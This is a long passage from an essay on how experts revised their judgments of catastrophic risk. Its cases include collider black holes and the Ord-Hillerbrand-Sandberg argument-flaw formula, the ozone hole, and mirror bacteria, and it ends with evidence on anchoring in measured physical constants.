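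Alvaro De Rujula, who led CERN's panel on the question, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Others proposed comparing the risk with that of a giant asteroid impact, which is about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ per year. Kent replied that the existence of an unavoidable danger does not justify taking a risk that could be avoided. He gave more weight to the objection that research has benefits, including a small chance of discoveries that save many lives, but pointed out that benefits can justify a risk without making it negligible.

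His arithmetic is sound, and multiplying probability by deaths is standard practice in other fields. But showing that a risk is below the target of 10⁻¹⁵ would require a kind of argument that is almost never wrong, and people do not produce arguments that reliable.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this difficulty into a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen in two ways that cannot both be true: with the argument sound or with it flawed. The total probability is therefore

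P(*X*) = P(*X* and *A*) + P(*X* and ¬*A*),

where ¬*A* means "not *A*". The chance that two things are both true is the chance of the second multiplied by the chance of the first given the second. Applied to both terms, this gives

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|¬*A*) P(¬*A*).

A safety report supplies only P(*X*|*A*), the chance of catastrophe *if* its reasoning is correct. Suppose that figure is one in a billion. Suppose also that one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, and that if this one does, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. Then

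P(*X*) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report contains a mistake. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change this estimate. Even if the report had given one in a trillion, the risk would still be about one in a million.

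The flaw rate in the example is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They count about 30 steps in the argument behind the supernova bound, so an error rate of only 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake. Even Kent's careful critique overstated one of the Brookhaven bounds by a factor of two until 2015, when he corrected it after a query from Eric Johnson. Ord and colleagues' own example of a faulty model, Castle Bravo, relies on the lithium explanation that Los Alamos physicists have since rejected.

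The weak point of the formula is P(*X*|¬*A*), the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails. The example uses one in a thousand, but the method provides no way to estimate that number. A flawed argument for safety is not evidence of danger, so people are left with the probability they would have assigned without it, which for some feared catastrophes is almost zero. Ord and colleagues discuss the objection that dropping a pencil might destroy the world by some unknown mechanism. They answer that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two possibilities cancel.

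They also applied the formula to the LHC. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, the second term (the chance that the safety case is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw) must stay below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%. They thought it "overly bold" to assume this without a further argument, and called for more study before the LHC went ahead.

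For black holes, such an argument seems available. Even if the white-dwarf calculation is wrong, a disaster would still require that the LHC can make black holes, that they fail to evaporate, and that they lose their charge anyway. If these conditions had chances of 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, a flaw in the calculation would leave a risk of at most 1 in 100,000, far below 0.15%. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, the expected number of deaths would be about six, which meets the illustrative limit of 1,000 but not Kent's standard of well under one. These inputs are guesses too, but they show why several separate reasons are worth more than one precise calculation. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for building their case this way. Separate reasons offer less protection if one misunderstanding of quantum gravity could invalidate several of them at once.

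A judge who has to decide whether to stop a collider faces the same problem with less knowledge of physics. She cannot check the equations, but she can ask who did, whether they had a stake in the answer, and how often earlier arguments had to be replaced. The LHC's record on these questions is mixed. Four of the five people who wrote the 2008 review worked at CERN, and the reasons for confidence about black holes had changed twice in a decade. But outsiders had examined the case closely, and the best-developed objection had received a specific answer. Kent recommends that experts with no stake in an experiment take part in such debates, and that society agree on an acceptable risk before anyone builds the machine.

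### Observation selection

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that observation selection distorts some of the cosmic-ray evidence. Suppose that in one possible universe cosmic rays never destroy planets, and in another they destroy 999 out of every 1,000 before intelligent life appears. Observers in both universes would see an intact planet with a long history, so they cannot infer from their own survival which kind of universe they live in.

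The problem is most damaging to the usual argument about vacuum decay. Jaffe and colleagues, following a 1983 analysis by Piet Hut and Martin Rees, estimated that about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energies had taken place in the part of the universe that could have affected us by now. RHIC was expected to produce 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, which gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the probability that it would cause a catastrophe. This bound relies on the observation that none of the natural collisions set off vacuum decay, but if one had, nobody would be alive to observe it.

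Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that our own survival would not bias, and used the dates at which planets form. If such catastrophes were common, most observers should live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe could destroy them. The Earth formed fairly late. According to Ord and colleagues, Tegmark and Bostrom combined this with the Brookhaven analysis to put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² per year. The new bound is still very low, but it is far weaker than 2 × 10⁻³⁶, and it depends on a model of planet formation and on disputed ways of reasoning about observers. The correction came five years after RHIC began running.

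This problem largely does not affect the white-dwarf argument or the supernova bound. A black hole could consume a distant white dwarf without harming anyone on Earth, so astronomers could have found that old white dwarfs were missing.

### What years of operation add

RHIC began colliding nuclei in 2000 and the LHC began colliding protons in 2009. No disaster has followed, but this by itself is weak evidence of safety. Fifteen years without an accident would normally justify an upper bound of only about 20% on the risk per year, and observation selection weakens even that. A slow disaster would also not be noticeable yet, since a trapped black hole might need tens of thousands of years to consume the Earth if spacetime has six dimensions.

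The measurements from RHIC are more useful as evidence than the absence of disaster, as with the Oak Ridge experiments on nitrogen. Physicists at RHIC counted the particles that contain strange quarks, and a simple model based on temperature and density predicted the numbers well. Ellis and colleagues used the model to argue that the LHC would be even less likely than RHIC to make strangelets, if they exist.

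The LHC's detectors have also not found the bursts of particles that evaporating black holes should produce. This makes it less likely that gravity becomes strong at the LHC's energies, a condition that every black-hole disaster scenario requires. The evidence against stable, neutral black holes is less direct, because they would exit the detectors without producing a burst.

Experience at one energy also does not show what will happen at a higher one. Physicists have discussed a collider of 100 TeV, about seven times the LHC's design energy, and Peskin notes that cosmic-ray collisions above that level are too rare to provide much experience. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, therefore redid the safety analysis for such a machine, recalculating how many black holes it would make, how many the Earth would trap and what they would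 do to dense stars. They ruled out the production of stable black holes that carry a charge.

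## Ozone depletion and mirror bacteria: dangers judged greater after study

Physicists became more confident that colliders were safe as they studied them, and biologists became less afraid of altered *E. coli*. But study made experts more worried about ozone depletion and mirror bacteria, which a list of famous false alarms leaves out. These cases show how concern can rise, though two are too few to establish how often it does.

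### How chlorine destroys ozone

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what would become of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners. Manufacturers valued CFCs because they react with almost nothing. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere removes them, and over several years they drift up to the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which attack ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule:

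Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule. The second frees the chlorine atom to destroy another and uses up an oxygen atom that might have formed new ozone. One chlorine atom can break up thousands of ozone molecules this way. It stops when it becomes part of a more stable compound, mainly hydrogen chloride or chlorine nitrate, and starts again if that compound breaks up. Any forecast of ozone loss therefore depended on how much chlorine these compounds would hold.

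Rowland and Molina predicted that CFCs would reduce ozone by 7% to 13% over the next hundred years, according to *The Hole Story* (1992), a skeptical article in *Reason* magazine. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported a rule of thumb that a 5% loss of ozone means about 10% more ultraviolet light. It also cited a 1982 US National Academy of Sciences estimate that each 1% loss would cause 12,000 to 30,000 additional cases of skin cancer.

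### Four estimates in eight years

The Academy made four estimates of how much ozone the world would eventually lose if people kept using CFCs. These were judgments of conditional severity because they assumed continued CFC use. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reports the first two estimates, and *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology from the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT), lists the other two.

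| Year | Eventual ozone loss | Main change in the chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% | Chemists had realized that chlorine nitrate holds some of the chlorine |
| 1979 | 16.5% | A new measurement implied that more chlorine would be free |
| 1982 | 5% to 9% | Later measurements implied that less would be free |
| 1984 | 2% to 4% | Further corrections lowered the figure again |

The 1979 estimate rose mainly because a laboratory measurement two years earlier had shown that one reaction was much faster than chemists had assumed. The stratosphere would therefore contain more hydroxyl, a reactive molecule that frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride. Chemists then found that other reactions remove hydroxyl faster than they had thought, which reversed most of the increase. At the Academy's rate for skin cancer, the 1979 estimate implied roughly 200,000 to 500,000 additional cases, and the 1984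 estimate implied 24,000 to 120,000.

Each of these revisions was based on evidence, and the 1984 estimate rested on better measurements than any before it. But it was still a poor basis for confidence, because an estimate that had more than doubled in three years and then fallen by over three-quarters in the next five could easily change again. As Jacobs notes, a British government report had warned in 1979 that scientists understood ozone depletion too poorly for such figures to mean much. The actual loss could be larger than estimated as well as smaller.

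By 1984 the danger seemed smaller. Reason reports that the Academy now thought total ozone might increase, because other gases from human activity could offset the effect of CFCs. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which called for more research and exchange of information, but they could not agree on limits for CFCs.

### The Antarctic ozone hole

Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey published measurements from Halley Bay, a research station on the Antarctic coast, showing that about 40% of the ozone overhead was disappearing each spring. October averages had fallen from about 300 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone in a column of air, to below 200. No model had predicted such a loss. Farman's group had at first suspected a faulty instrument and held the results back while they checked.

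An American satellite, Nimbus 7, had been passing over the same region since 1978. Its data-processing software marked readings below 180 units as probable errors because nobody had seen values that low. NASA kept these readings, though people often say the computer threw them away, and its scientists had noticed the cluster of suspect values before Farman's paper appeared. But they were slow to believe the satellite because a ground station at the South Pole had reported normal ozone, apparently by mistake. In August 1985 NASA's Donald Heath showed satellite images of a hole about as large as the continental United States.

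The hole did not directly contradict the Academy's forecast of a slow worldwide decline of 2% to 4%. A 40% loss over an area the size of the continental United States, about 1.6% of the Earth's surface, lowers the global average by only about 0.6%, and only for part of the year. But a far larger local loss had already happened and no model had produced it, so the models evidently lacked an important process.

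Many of the models could not have produced a hole over Antarctica. *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, a chapter by Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues in a 1985 international assessment, still included forecasts from one-dimensional models. Like the first nuclear winter model, these treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, so they could not show how ozone varied with latitude.

### Reactions on ice clouds

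The missing process takes place on the surface of cloud particles. In the Antarctic winter, strong winds circle the pole and keep warmer air out. The stratosphere inside them falls below about −78 °C, cold enough for thin clouds of ice and nitric acid to form. In 1986 the American atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon and her colleagues proposed that the two compounds that normally hold chlorine react with each other on these particles:

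HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

This reaction is extremely slow when both compounds are gases, so modelers had reasonably ignored it. On ice, however, it quickly converts chlorine from a form that does not destroy ozone into molecules that even weak sunlight can split. The reaction also produces nitric acid, which stays in the ice and so cannot help convert the chlorine back. When the sun returns in spring, large amounts of chlorine start destroying ozone at once.

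Other scientists thought winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below, or blamed the cycle of solar activity. In August and September 1987, research aircraft flew from southern Chile into the ozone hole. As they entered it, their instruments recorded a steep rise in chlorine monoxide (ClO) and a matching fall in ozone, a pattern that neither the wind nor the solar explanation predicted.

### A disaster that people prevented

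Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987, before scientists had finished analyzing those flights. The treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments turned the cut into a phaseout. But in early March 1988, the chairman of DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, told US senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Later that month, after an international panel reported that ozone was also declining over the populated northern latitudes, the company said it would stop making CFCs.

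Global ozone has fallen by about 4% since the late 1970s, according to CHISE's *Ozone depletion*. Although the world was cutting CFCs, the loss took only a few decades to reach the top of the Academy's 1984 range for the *eventual* loss. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated what would have happened if production had instead grown by 3% a year. In their model, two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. The Academy had assumed roughly constant emissions rather than decades of unchecked growth, so its error explains only part of the gap between the two figures.

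The chemistry behind the warnings about ozone depletion was right and the damage had begun, so the case was not a false alarm, even though the catastrophe never came.

### Why a reversed bacterium might be dangerous

The second case concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, a property called *chirality*. Life mostly uses one form of each. The amino acids in proteins are left-handed, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. Handedness matters because biological molecules work by fitting together. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, told Scientific American to think of hands in gloves, since a left glove won't fit a right hand.

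A mirror bacterium would have the reversed form of every such molecule. Its parts would fit one another, so it should live and divide as well as its ordinary counterpart. Evolution could not produce one, because it works in small steps and all the molecules would have to be reversed at once, but scientists might eventually build one in a laboratory.

According to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an online essay from December 2024, most scientists who had considered mirror bacteria assumed they would be harmless because their molecules would not fit ours. But the body's defenses also depend on molecules fitting together. In the 1970s, K-12 carrying a toxin gene failed to make animals sick because bacteria need several other abilities to cause disease. A mirror bacterium might need fewer of them. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs,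 and the immune system clears them. If it could not recognize mirror bacteria, they might keep growing.

Mirror bacteria might also escape many of the natural enemies of ordinary bacteria. Viruses called phages kill ordinary bacteria, and larger microbes eat them. Phages could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria could not use much of the food that suits ordinary microbes, but they could use some nutrients that have no handedness. Even if they grew slowly, their population would increase as long as births exceeded deaths. Suppose an ordinary strain grows by 100% a day and loses as much to its enemies, so that its numbers stay level. A mirror strain that grew by only 30% a day but lost 10% would double in about four days. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are unknown, but they show why slow growth would not guarantee that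 mirror bacteria died out.

### From an exciting project to a warning

Scientists imagined mirror life long before they worried about it. Louis Pasteur, who discovered chirality in the 1840s, later speculated about a mirror-image living world. When chemists made the first mirror protein in 1992, other chemists warned in *Science* that mirror organisms "would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life" (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). Few people pursued the warning, because nobody was close to making such an organism.

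*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reports that mirror bacteria became a favorite when about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia in February 2019 to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," said John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who builds synthetic cells. Mirror bacteria might make long-lasting drugs or offer clues to the origin of life. The chemist Jack Szostak told Harvard Magazine that another motive was the challenge itself. The foundation later awarded a grant of $4 million according to Ireland, or $3 million according to McCarty and Moorhouse in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Chinese and European agencies funded related work.

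Glass later noticed that the meeting had included no immunologist or specialist in infectious disease. The chemists at the meeting also did not realize how far biologists had come in building cells from nonliving parts, and the biologists did not know how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become.

The reassessment of mirror bacteria started with a search for neglected biological dangers by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had also funded research on nuclear winter. In 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Esvelt grew worried about mirror life and in February 2022 described his reasoning to David Relman, an infectious disease specialist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman then asked immunologists, ecologists and other microbiologists whether he had. None of them had a reassuring answer, and each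 found some part of the problem new.

Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried when he first heard the argument in 2024. Mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape, so he saw no reason why a mirror shape should be different. Then he considered the earlier steps, in which cells use chiral proteins to detect and seize invaders. If those proteins fail, the body may never make antibodies.

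Three other scientists had more to lose by changing their minds. Adamala had shared the 2019 grant for mirror cells, and McCarty and Moorhouse name Michael Kay, a biochemist at the University of Utah, among those who had worked toward creating them. Glass had spent much of twenty years on synthetic cells and said he started to feel ill as he went through the arguments. People seldom abandon their own research programs without a strong reason, so these reversals are some evidence of the danger. They are less informative about how many experts heard the same arguments and stayed unconvinced, because those experts would not have signed the resulting paper.

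### What the 2024 paper claimed

In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues published *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* in *Science*, alongside a 299-page technical report. They wrote that most of them had started out skeptical. They now could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and fatally infect a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, and they thought even a less successful one might do irreversible harm.

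The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria gave no probability. "Cannot rule out" is a weak claim about likelihood, and their argument is mostly about how severe the harm would be if it occurred. The direct evidence is also limited. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist the cutting that normally alerts the immune system, and that they do not reliably trigger antibodies. But a whole bacterium contains many other molecules, and nobody has a mirror bacterium to test.

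The scientists also rejected the remedy that had worked for recombinant DNA, which was to weaken the bacterium so that it could not survive outside the laboratory. Engineers could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient that does not occur in nature, much as geneticists weakened K-12. But accidents and evolution might defeat this safeguard, and once a weakened version existed, someone else could remove the safeguard fairly easily. Drugs might protect some people, but nobody could treat every wild plant and animal. Adamala and colleagues saw little benefit that would justify these dangers, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without bacteria. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would be safe, and that research on mirror molecules for medicine continue.

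### What the critics say

Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, considers mirror organisms far beyond present science. Zhu (2025) objected that the discussion had shifted abruptly toward hard limits on basic research. Other estimates put mirror life 10 to 30 years away. A longer wait makes a near-term catastrophe less likely and is a fair reason not to rush into broad restrictions, but it does not affect what a mirror bacterium would do once it existed.

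Andrew Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas at Austin, also disputes how severe the danger is. He expects mirror bacteria to compete badly with ordinary ones, and told Ornes that as a threat to humanity they were "position 382 on my list". Biologists made a similar argument about recombinant microbes in the 1970s, and it proved correct for K-12. The argument is less persuasive for mirror bacteria, which would have special protection from predators and viruses that K-12 lacked, though it is unclear how much this would help a poorly fed microbe.

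Other critics point to glycans, sugar chains that occur naturally in both left- and right-handed forms, including on some microbes that cause disease. The immune system can recognize both forms, so a mirror bacterium might not be invisible to it. But recognizing an invader is only a first step, and the body also uses chiral proteins to seize and destroy it.

Researchers could safely settle part of this disagreement by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, without making anything that reproduces. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, has drawn up a list of such experiments. Its computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert there, told Ireland that the immune question was the next big thing to check.

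### Official reviews and proposed limits

By 2026 several official bodies had taken up the warning. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently reviewed the 2024 analysis and supported its key findings. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. The World Health Organization, in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), called catastrophic harm plausible, and in March the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* urged that international guardrails be in place well before anyone could build such an organism. These statements are not all separate confirmations, since the WHO's account, for example, draws heavily on the *Science* paper.

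The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) reports more uncertainty about the danger. It summarizes, without endorsing, the views expressed at a September 2025 workshop, which the Academies held at the request of a nonprofit that several of the paper's authors advise. Participants said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking, and they disagreed about how mirror cells would fare in nature. Some wanted a research program to reduce disagreement among experts, and one thought it was too early to choose measures for reducing the risk.

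Some funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, have said they will not pay for research leading to mirror microbes. It is harder to agree on where research should stop before that point. Adamala and others would draw the line at a mirror ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins, because they think it would be fairly easy to get from there to a living cell. Zhu wants to develop one because it could make useful medicines, and he thinks a ribosome is still far from an organism. In November 2026, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield 2026) reported a possible way to detect mirror life, which might give some warning if limits failed.

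### What the earlier assessments had left out

In both cases, concern rose because of something outside the earlier assessments. The Academy's panels spent eight years refining their account of reactions between gases, but the ozone hole depended on reactions on ice. Their range of 2% to 4% covered only uncertainty about processes already in the models, not the possibility that a process was missing. Measurements exposed the omission. The scientists who wanted to build mirror cells knew a great deal about chemistry and cell construction, but the danger, if it is real, is a matter of immunology and ecology. So far, the case for it rests mainly on experts from different fields comparing what they already knew.

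## What caused the revisions

In the four cases that ended in reassurance, people who wanted the work to go ahead did the most to lower concern. Outsiders did the most to raise concern about ozone depletion and mirror bacteria. In the table, "proponents" are people who favored the technology or experiment, "critics" are people who disputed a published estimate, and "outsiders" are people who came from another field or had no part in the earlier assessments.

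| Case | What experts judged | First verdict | Strongest concern | Present verdict | Years from first to present verdict | Main cause of change | Who changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition | Likelihood | Possible (1942) | The whole atmosphere burns (1942) | Impossible | 37 | Limits from well-tested physics | Proponents |
| Recombinant DNA | Likelihood | Unknown, so defer some work (1974) | Epidemics or cancer from escaped bacteria (1974–1976) | K-12 harmless; misuse still a danger | 3 | Direct experiments and a safer host | Proponents, with outside specialists |
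| Nuclear winter | Severity | Smoke might dim the Sun (1982) | Land at about −20 °C (1983) | Disputed | 44, unsettled | Better models and different wars | Critics, then the theory's supporters |
| Grey goo | Likelihood and speed | Biosphere gone in days (1986) | A threat to human survival (2000) | Accident unlikely; misuse possible | 18 | Changed design, then loss of interest | Proponents |
| Collider black holes | Likelihood | Out of reach (1999) | A trapped black hole swallows the Earth (2001–2008) | No conceivable danger | 9 | Natural-analogue argument | Proponents, pressed by critics |
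| Ozone depletion | Severity if CFC use continued | 7% to 13% loss in a century (1974) | A 40% spring loss that no model predicted (1985) | Real, and largely averted | 14 | Field measurements | Outsiders |
| Mirror bacteria | Severity if someone made one | Harmless and worth making (2019) | Fatal infections across many species (2024) | Plausible but disputed | 5 | Knowledge from other fields | Outsiders, then proponents |

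The year counts are rough because experts seldom changed their minds on a single date. Bethe rejected ignition within weeks in 1942, but Weaver and Wood did not publish their general result until 1979. The count for recombinant DNA ends with the 1977 Falmouth workshop, although the rules kept loosening until 1982.

### What closed a question and what only quieted it

One way to rank the causes is by how hard it would be to reopen the question. From firmest to weakest, they are limits from well-tested physics, arguments from natural analogues, direct experiments, operating records, better models, changed designs or scenarios, and loss of interest. Only the middle of this order is debatable.

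A limit derived from well-tested physics applies even to designs that nobody has thought of yet. Whatever a bomb's design, the air it heats loses energy faster than it produces energy. To reopen the question of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, someone would have to overturn physics on which many unrelated experiments depend. But such a limit is only as firm as its least certain input. Freitas's argument about waste heat uses equally solid physics, yet the warning time it predicts could be months or almost nothing, depending on how much heat is released by a machine that nobody has designed.

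Natural-analogue arguments rely on events that have already happened, so they can cover effects that no theorist has imagined. They are weaker when the natural events differ from those in the laboratory. The cosmic-ray argument did not cover slow, neutral black holes until Giddings and Mangano found stars dense enough to stop them, and observation selection still weakens the version about vacuum decay. A critic can reopen such a question by finding a difference that matters, as Plaga tried to do.

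Direct experiments give trustworthy answers, but only to narrow questions. The polyoma tests could settle little about hosts other than K-12 or about deliberate misuse. Experiments can also confirm a danger, as the 1987 flights into the ozone hole did. For a worldwide catastrophe, the most decisive experiment is often too dangerous to run, so researchers have to test parts of the scenario separately.

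Operating records are weaker than they look. After *N* trials without an accident, the usual upper bound of about 3/*N* per trial still allows the expected number of accidents over the next *N* trials to be as high as

*N* × 3/*N* = 3.

A record of any length cannot rule out a few accidents in the next period of the same length. People can accept that risk if each accident would kill one person, but not if it would kill everyone.

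Better models correct known mistakes, but the next improvement may raise or lower the estimate. Three-dimensional models lowered the first nuclear winter estimates. After 2007, models that reached higher into the stratosphere raised the estimates for small nuclear wars. Improvements to the chemistry in ozone models had brought the forecast loss to its lowest point just before Farman's group reported the ozone hole.

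Experts revised some judgments because the design or scenario had changed, which left them with an easier question than the original one. Biologists standardized on the K-12 strain of E. coli, Drexler moved from free-living machines to factories, and the superpowers dismantled nuclear weapons. These changes reduced the danger but did not show that the original fear was mistaken. The danger returns if anyone goes back to a hardier microbe, a free-living machine or a larger arsenal.

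Research on nuclear winter nearly stopped when the Cold War ended, and when it resumed the new estimates were alarming again. A loss of interest in a risk is not evidence about the risk itself. Physical limits, natural analogues and experiments can settle a question because they show what is physically possible, which human decisions don't change. Designs and arsenals can't settle it in the same way because people can change them.

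### Does study lower fear?

Further study made experts less worried in four of the seven cases, but that count means little because ozone depletion and mirror bacteria were included because study made experts more worried. Experts also became more worried at times in the cases that ended in reassurance, as when physicists realized that colliders might be able to make black holes after all.

Estimates usually fell when researchers refined earlier work on a danger, partly because the first person to describe a danger tends to assume the worst about whatever is unknown. They usually rose when someone added a process or a field of knowledge that earlier work had left out. Including extra dimensions, ice clouds and the immune system raised estimates, as did including smoke, which studies of nuclear war had ignored until 1982.

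Even the narrower claim has exceptions. The first nuclear winter model left out the oceans, and adding them reduced the predicted cooling. The discovery of introns made random pieces of animal DNA less worrying. The forecast of ozone loss more than doubled between 1976 and 1979 because chemists had remeasured a known reaction.

### Do insiders understate risk?

Some insiders defended their own projects. DuPont's chairman was still resisting dramatic cuts in CFCs in March 1988, weeks before the company said it would stop making them. But insiders also first raised the alarm about ignition of the atmosphere (Teller), recombinant DNA (Pollack, Singer, Berg and their colleagues) and grey goo (Drexler). Wilczek, who introduced the public to strangelets, later helped to review RHIC's safety. Insiders' mistakes did not always favor their own project either. An error in the Brookhaven reviewers'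 black-hole ratio exaggerated the danger by a factor of billions.

Experts seem to judge a danger poorly when it belongs to a field other than their own, and they can err in either direction. The synthetic biologists of 2019 had no immunologist among them and underestimated the risk, if the later warning is right. The molecular biologists at Asilomar knew little about epidemics and overestimated the danger of the E. coli strain K-12. An outsider who hears that experts are calm or alarmed should therefore check which field the danger belongs to.

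### Do conclusions outlive the arguments for them?

The colliders are the best example. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, traces how physicists kept concluding that colliders were safe while replacing their reasons. Johnson says that after a pioneer of the theory of black-hole evaporation questioned Hawking radiation in 2004, CERN stopped relying on it as a safety argument and commissioned the work that led to the white-dwarf analysis. He thinks this history could be a sign of research aimed at a desired result. He also quotes John Ellis, who worked on the 2008 review, telling *Physics World* in 2010 that the safety reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion".

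Ellis's remark is less damning in context. He meant that the same cosmic-ray argument counters every new speculation about colliders, so in his view one good reason had been there all along. But that argument had a gap for neutral black holes until 2008, so if he was already confident before then, the published reasons did not yet fully support his confidence.

Other experts also kept their conclusions when their arguments or inputs changed. Smalley first argued that Drexler's assemblers would not work because their fingers would be too fat and sticky, and later because they would operate without water. Turco and colleagues changed most of their inputs but reported nearly the same nuclear winter.

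A conclusion can outlast an argument for it because it is true and has several independent supports, or because the people who hold it are looking for reasons to keep it. Changes in their confidence between one argument and the next can help distinguish these cases. People who lose a reason they were relying on should become less sure until they find another. If their confidence never drops, that reason probably was not what convinced them.

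Some expert judgments clearly did change. Curtiss gave up his fears about K-12, and Adamala, Glass and Kay came to oppose a project they had hoped to pursue. The discovery of the ozone hole contradicted the Academy's forecast of a small, gradual ozone loss. Even in the collider case, the claim that no foreseeable machine could make a black hole lasted only two years, although the broader conclusion that colliders were safe did not change.

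### Reviewers with a stake in the answer

Brookhaven and CERN each commissioned the main safety reviews of their own colliders. The NIH funded gene splicing and wrote the rules for it, and the bomb project's physicists assessed the danger of their own bomb. Disinterested experts can be hard to find. CERN says that half the world's particle physicists do research there, and Johnson argues that most of the others are their friends and acquaintances. Steven Giddings was not on CERN's staff when he and Mangano wrote the white-dwarf analysis, but CERN had already approved him for a visiting position.

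Johnson also argues that a full safety assessment may need the knowledge that the experiment is meant to supply, such as whether Hawking radiation exists or how many dimensions space has. Reviewers without a stake would face the same problem. Giddings and Mangano avoided it by analyzing each number of dimensions separately and assuming that black holes would not evaporate.

Independent review changed verdicts mainly when it brought new data. Readings from the Farman group's own instrument in Antarctica overturned a forecast that expert panels had only adjusted over the years. People who reexamined an existing argument more often narrowed its claims. Kent's criticism, for instance, led the Brookhaven reviewers to withdraw a claim about their bounds but keep their verdict that RHIC was safe. Germany's biosafety committee examined the case against mirror bacteria and largely agreed with it.

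Reviews can also fail even when the reviewers badly want to find mistakes. In 2007 one of the LHC's magnet units exploded during a test because of a design flaw. Fermilab, the American laboratory that built it, had nothing to gain from a broken magnet. According to its director, four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 still missed "some very simple balance of forces". Removing conflicts of interest would not have caught this error, but an earlier physical test might have.

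### How experts update in other fields

Few researchers have followed experts as they revised judgments of catastrophe, so most evidence on updating comes from fields where researchers eventually find better answers. Physicists, for example, publish the value of a constant with a margin of error, and later measure the constant more accurately.

In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, first published in 1986, Henrion and Fischhoff (2002) compared the margins of error reported for physical constants with later results. They counted a new result as a surprise if it differed from the old one by more than 2.3 times the old result's standard deviation, the usual measure of how far off a result is likely to be. If the margins had been right, about 2% of new results would have been surprises. The actual share was between about 10% and 40%, according to Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999) in *The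 Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*.

The problem extends beyond a few constants. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. If errors followed the usual bell curve, two results would differ by more than five times their combined uncertainty about once in 2 million comparisons. Differences that large occurred in 2% of comparisons in medical research and 2.4% in particle physics. The rate was 12% when separate laboratories measured the same thing without knowing the expected answer or one another's results. Harder measurements may partly explain the higher rate, but it is also what one would expect if scientists elsewhere were steering their results toward values they already knew.

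Measurements of the speed of light give more direct evidence of such anchoring. *Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) describes a very precise experiment, published in 1935, that gave 299,774 kilometers per second. Over the next six years, three measurements by a different method came within 3 kilometers per second of that figure. The American physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence in 1942 and recommended 299,776, plus or minus 4. In 1957 physicists adopted 299,792.5, about four of Birge's standard deviations above his value.

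Birge later noticed that eight results from this period, obtained by four methods, had agreed with one another twice as well as their margins of error implied they should. He explained that an experimenter whose first result is far from the accepted value looks for errors until the result comes close to it, and then stops. Radar engineers helped expose the mistake because the official speed of light gave them wrong distances. Like the British team in Antarctica, they had practical measurements and no particular attachment to the accepted figure.

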